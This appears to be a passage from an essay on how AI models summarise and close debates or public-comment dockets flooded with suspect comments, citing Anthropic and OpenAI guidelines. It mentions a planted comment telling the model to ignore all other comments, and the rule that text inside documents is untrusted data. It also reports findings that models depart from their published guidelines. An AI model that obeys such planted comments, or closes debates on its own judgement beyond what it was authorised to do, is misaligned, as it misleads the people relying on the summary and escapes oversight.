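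A reasonable standard is to count a treatment as plausible if something in the record supports it, or if similar discussions have had as many false comments as it assumes. If the assistant had to allow for the conceivable case that all 1,000 comments are false, it could never name an outcome, but if it considered only the treatment it thought most likely, it would again be choosing a figure for the reader. The assistant should decide which treatments are plausible before looking at how each one affects the result.

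That still takes judgement, and the allowance of 50 comments a side is only an illustration. This is another reason to report how many false comments would change the result. A reader who thinks 50 is too low can then compare that number with their own estimate.

### Advising a closer

A human closer can ask the participants questions, request an investigation and take responsibility for the result. The assistant can therefore give conditional advice to a closer, though such advice would be less useful to a newspaper reader.

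In the forum debate with three suspect accounts, the assistant could draft two closing statements, one saying the community had voted to delete the article and the other saying it had voted to keep it. Each would begin by stating what it assumes about the accounts. The closer would then have to find out which assumption is right or leave the thread open. With a single polished draft, a tired closer could too easily sign without noticing that three accounts had decided the outcome.

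The assistant should also show the closer the comments it discounted. If it gave no weight to eight accounts, the closer should be able to read all their comments in a few minutes.

### Closing a thread without a human

An assistant that is able to close a thread should do so only if someone with the power to close it has delegated that authority. A participant in a dispute has no more right to close it through an assistant than by hand. A moderator may have the right to delegate a close, if the community has agreed that moderators can do so.

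The close should also be easy to reverse. If an assistant wrongly ends a debate about a forum's logo, a moderator can reopen it in a minute. If the close triggers the award of a contract or the permanent deletion of an archive, reopening the thread won't undo the damage.

Participants need a way to appeal to a human, and enough information to use it. If the assistant gave eight comments less weight because the accounts were new, it should say so rather than report only that "the consensus is to delete," so that the owners of those accounts can respond to the reason.

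Human ratification means that a named person must approve the close before it takes effect. It is worth requiring when the result is hard to reverse, affects people outside the community, or depends on an assumption about suspect accounts. For a minor thread with a clear result, a right to appeal afterwards is probably enough.

| The assistant's role | The outcome survives every plausible treatment | The outcome depends on suspect input |
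|---|---|---|
| Summarises for a user | State the outcome and why it survives | Give both counts and the deciding assumption |
| Advises a human closer | Draft one closing statement | Draft one for each assumption |
| Can close the thread itself | Close it, if the close is authorised, reversible and open to appeal | Leave it open and refer it to a human |

Because an open thread can reward whoever wants no result, the referral should name the assumption that a human needs to check.

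*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes how ratification might work on a deliberation platform. Participants could challenge any clause of an AI-written statement that misrepresented what they said. Facilitators could veto the statement if they recorded their reasons, and a set share of active participants, such as 20%, could force a reconsideration. A random group of participants would review the final draft before everyone voted on it. Software would flag bursts of submissions, but participants would know the criteria and could appeal. Under the proposal, the AI should never make the decision. The paper gives no trial results. It estimates that the facilitators' review would take about 30 minutes for 500 participants and more than 24 hours for 50,000.

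Most of these safeguards count accounts, so false accounts could control them too. If 400 of 1,000 accounts were false, they could force a reconsideration by themselves, and a random review group of 20 would contain about eight of them. The proposal also lets people with uncommon views make more challenges. An account in a group with 5% of participants would get about 4.9 challenges per round, compared with 3.8 for an account in a group with 60%. This helps real minorities but also rewards anyone who invents a small one. Ratification by participants therefore needs verified membership. Without that, it is safer for an official or moderator who is answerable for the result to ratify it.

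### A user who wants opponents dismissed as bots

Suppose a campaign worker who supports the clinic rule uploads the docket and asks for a press release calling the opposition "mostly bots". The assistant can help with the press release but shouldn't include that claim, because nothing in the docket shows that software wrote or sent the comments.

The evidence supports a weaker statement: "More than half of the comments against the rule arrived within a few hours of each other and made the same points in the same order. The agency should find out who sent them." This is one-sided, as press releases are, but accurate. The assistant should tell the worker that a membership drive could explain the pattern, since the opponents will probably say so.

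If the worker then supplies server records showing that one computer submitted all 400 comments within ten seconds, the assistant should revise its view and conclude that software almost certainly submitted them. The records still wouldn't show whether 400 real people had agreed to the submissions.

### The best argument comes from the suspect cluster

Suppose only one comment in the docket points out that the cost estimate leaves out weekend shifts, and that comment belongs to the cluster. An assistant that excluded the cluster without reading it would miss the strongest objection to the rule.

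If the weekend shifts really are missing, the assistant should list the point with the other arguments and give it the prominence it deserves. It should mention its doubts about the sender when it discusses the count, because putting "according to a possibly fake comment" in front of the argument would make a sound point seem weak.

If the comment were instead a nurse's testimony that weekend shifts had bankrupted her clinic, the assistant should report it as unverified and suggest how to check it, perhaps through the clinic's public accounts.

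If a decisive argument in a wiki debate appears only in a suspect account's late comment, the assistant should suggest that someone raise it openly before the close so that established editors can reply.

### The suspicious comments favour the operator's side

An operator is the company or public body that deploys an assistant and sets its instructions. Suppose a property developer runs an online consultation about its own housing project and uses an assistant to summarise the responses. Of 1,000 responses, 700 support the project, and 400 of those look suspicious. The developer has told the assistant to emphasise community enthusiasm.

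The assistant should treat these 400 comments the same way it would treat 400 suspicious comments against the project. One way to test this is to swap "support" and "oppose" throughout the responses and run the summary again. If the summary gives the cluster a paragraph when it opposes the project but only a footnote when it supports the project, the assistant is biased, even if no one intended it to be.

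Operators can reasonably limit what an assistant does. The developer might want only a list of suggestions for the playground, with no counts. But the developer shouldn't be able to make the assistant announce 70% support while hiding a known reason to doubt that figure. If the developer forbids any mention of the cluster, the assistant can tell readers that it won't estimate support.

The company that built the model may also have an interest in the outcome. The planned New Mexico data centre would serve OpenAI, and residents there found false names on comments supporting it. If the state used an OpenAI model to summarise that docket, the summary should disclose the connection, and someone should check the labels given to comments on both sides, either with another developer's model or by hand. Nothing suggests that the model would favour the project, but readers would still have good reason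 to ask whether it did.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on judgement, in the hope that Claude will understand a situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised it in October around five values, including honesty and human agency. Neither company wrote its document for flooded dockets, so applying them here takes some inference.

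Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than orders. OpenAI's first Model Spec took the same position. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by Mowshowitz, quotes its rule that models should assume quoted text, attachments and tool output contain untrusted data. The October revision left the order of authority fundamentally unchanged and added manipulation by third parties to its list of risks, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A comment that orders the model to ignore all other comments therefore has no authority. By inference, the assistant should also tell the user about the attempt and still list any genuine argument in the same comment.

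On political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information in neutral language, without creating a false balance where the evidence favours one side. OpenAI makes objectivity the default. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it has guessed what they would like. That fits the campaign worker's case, since a request for a one-sided press release is explicit. Applying the same tests for suspicious comments to both sides follows naturally from these principles, though it goes beyond what they say.

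Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, and discourages deliberate vagueness. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that is truthful about what it does would seem to have to disclose that it left out 400 comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would cover a user's claim that the opponents are bots. None of this requires the assistant to give two counts, but giving only one, without explanation, would be hard to reconcile with these guidelines.

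Both companies also limit what a model should do alone. Anthropic prefers Claude to raise a concern, ask for authorisation or decline a task rather than take drastic action by itself. In a passage of the October Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would come close to this if it voided a debate because it thought the participants would have agreed under better conditions.

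These limits mainly protect the people who give the model instructions. Anthropic describes Claude's "principals" as Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. The commenters are usually none of these. OpenAI asks for care towards everyone affected, but it has moved its rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. A moderator's permission might therefore satisfy the rule even if the participants never agreed to let software close their debate. The case for giving participants notice and an appeal comes more from Wikipedia's norms than from either company's document.

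A published document also doesn't guarantee a model's behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found gaps between the developers' guidelines and the models' behaviour. For example, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees although its guidelines called for rational optimism. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI said in October that its models didn't yet fully follow the new Model Spec. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having obvious answers, which makes them a poor guide to difficult cases.

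An agency that plans to use an assistant should test it on a docket where the agency already knows which comments are genuine. It could take 600 genuine comments, add 400 invented ones, and see whether the report mentions the cluster of invented comments. In a second test, it could instead add 400 genuine letters from an open membership drive and see whether the assistant calls the writers fake.
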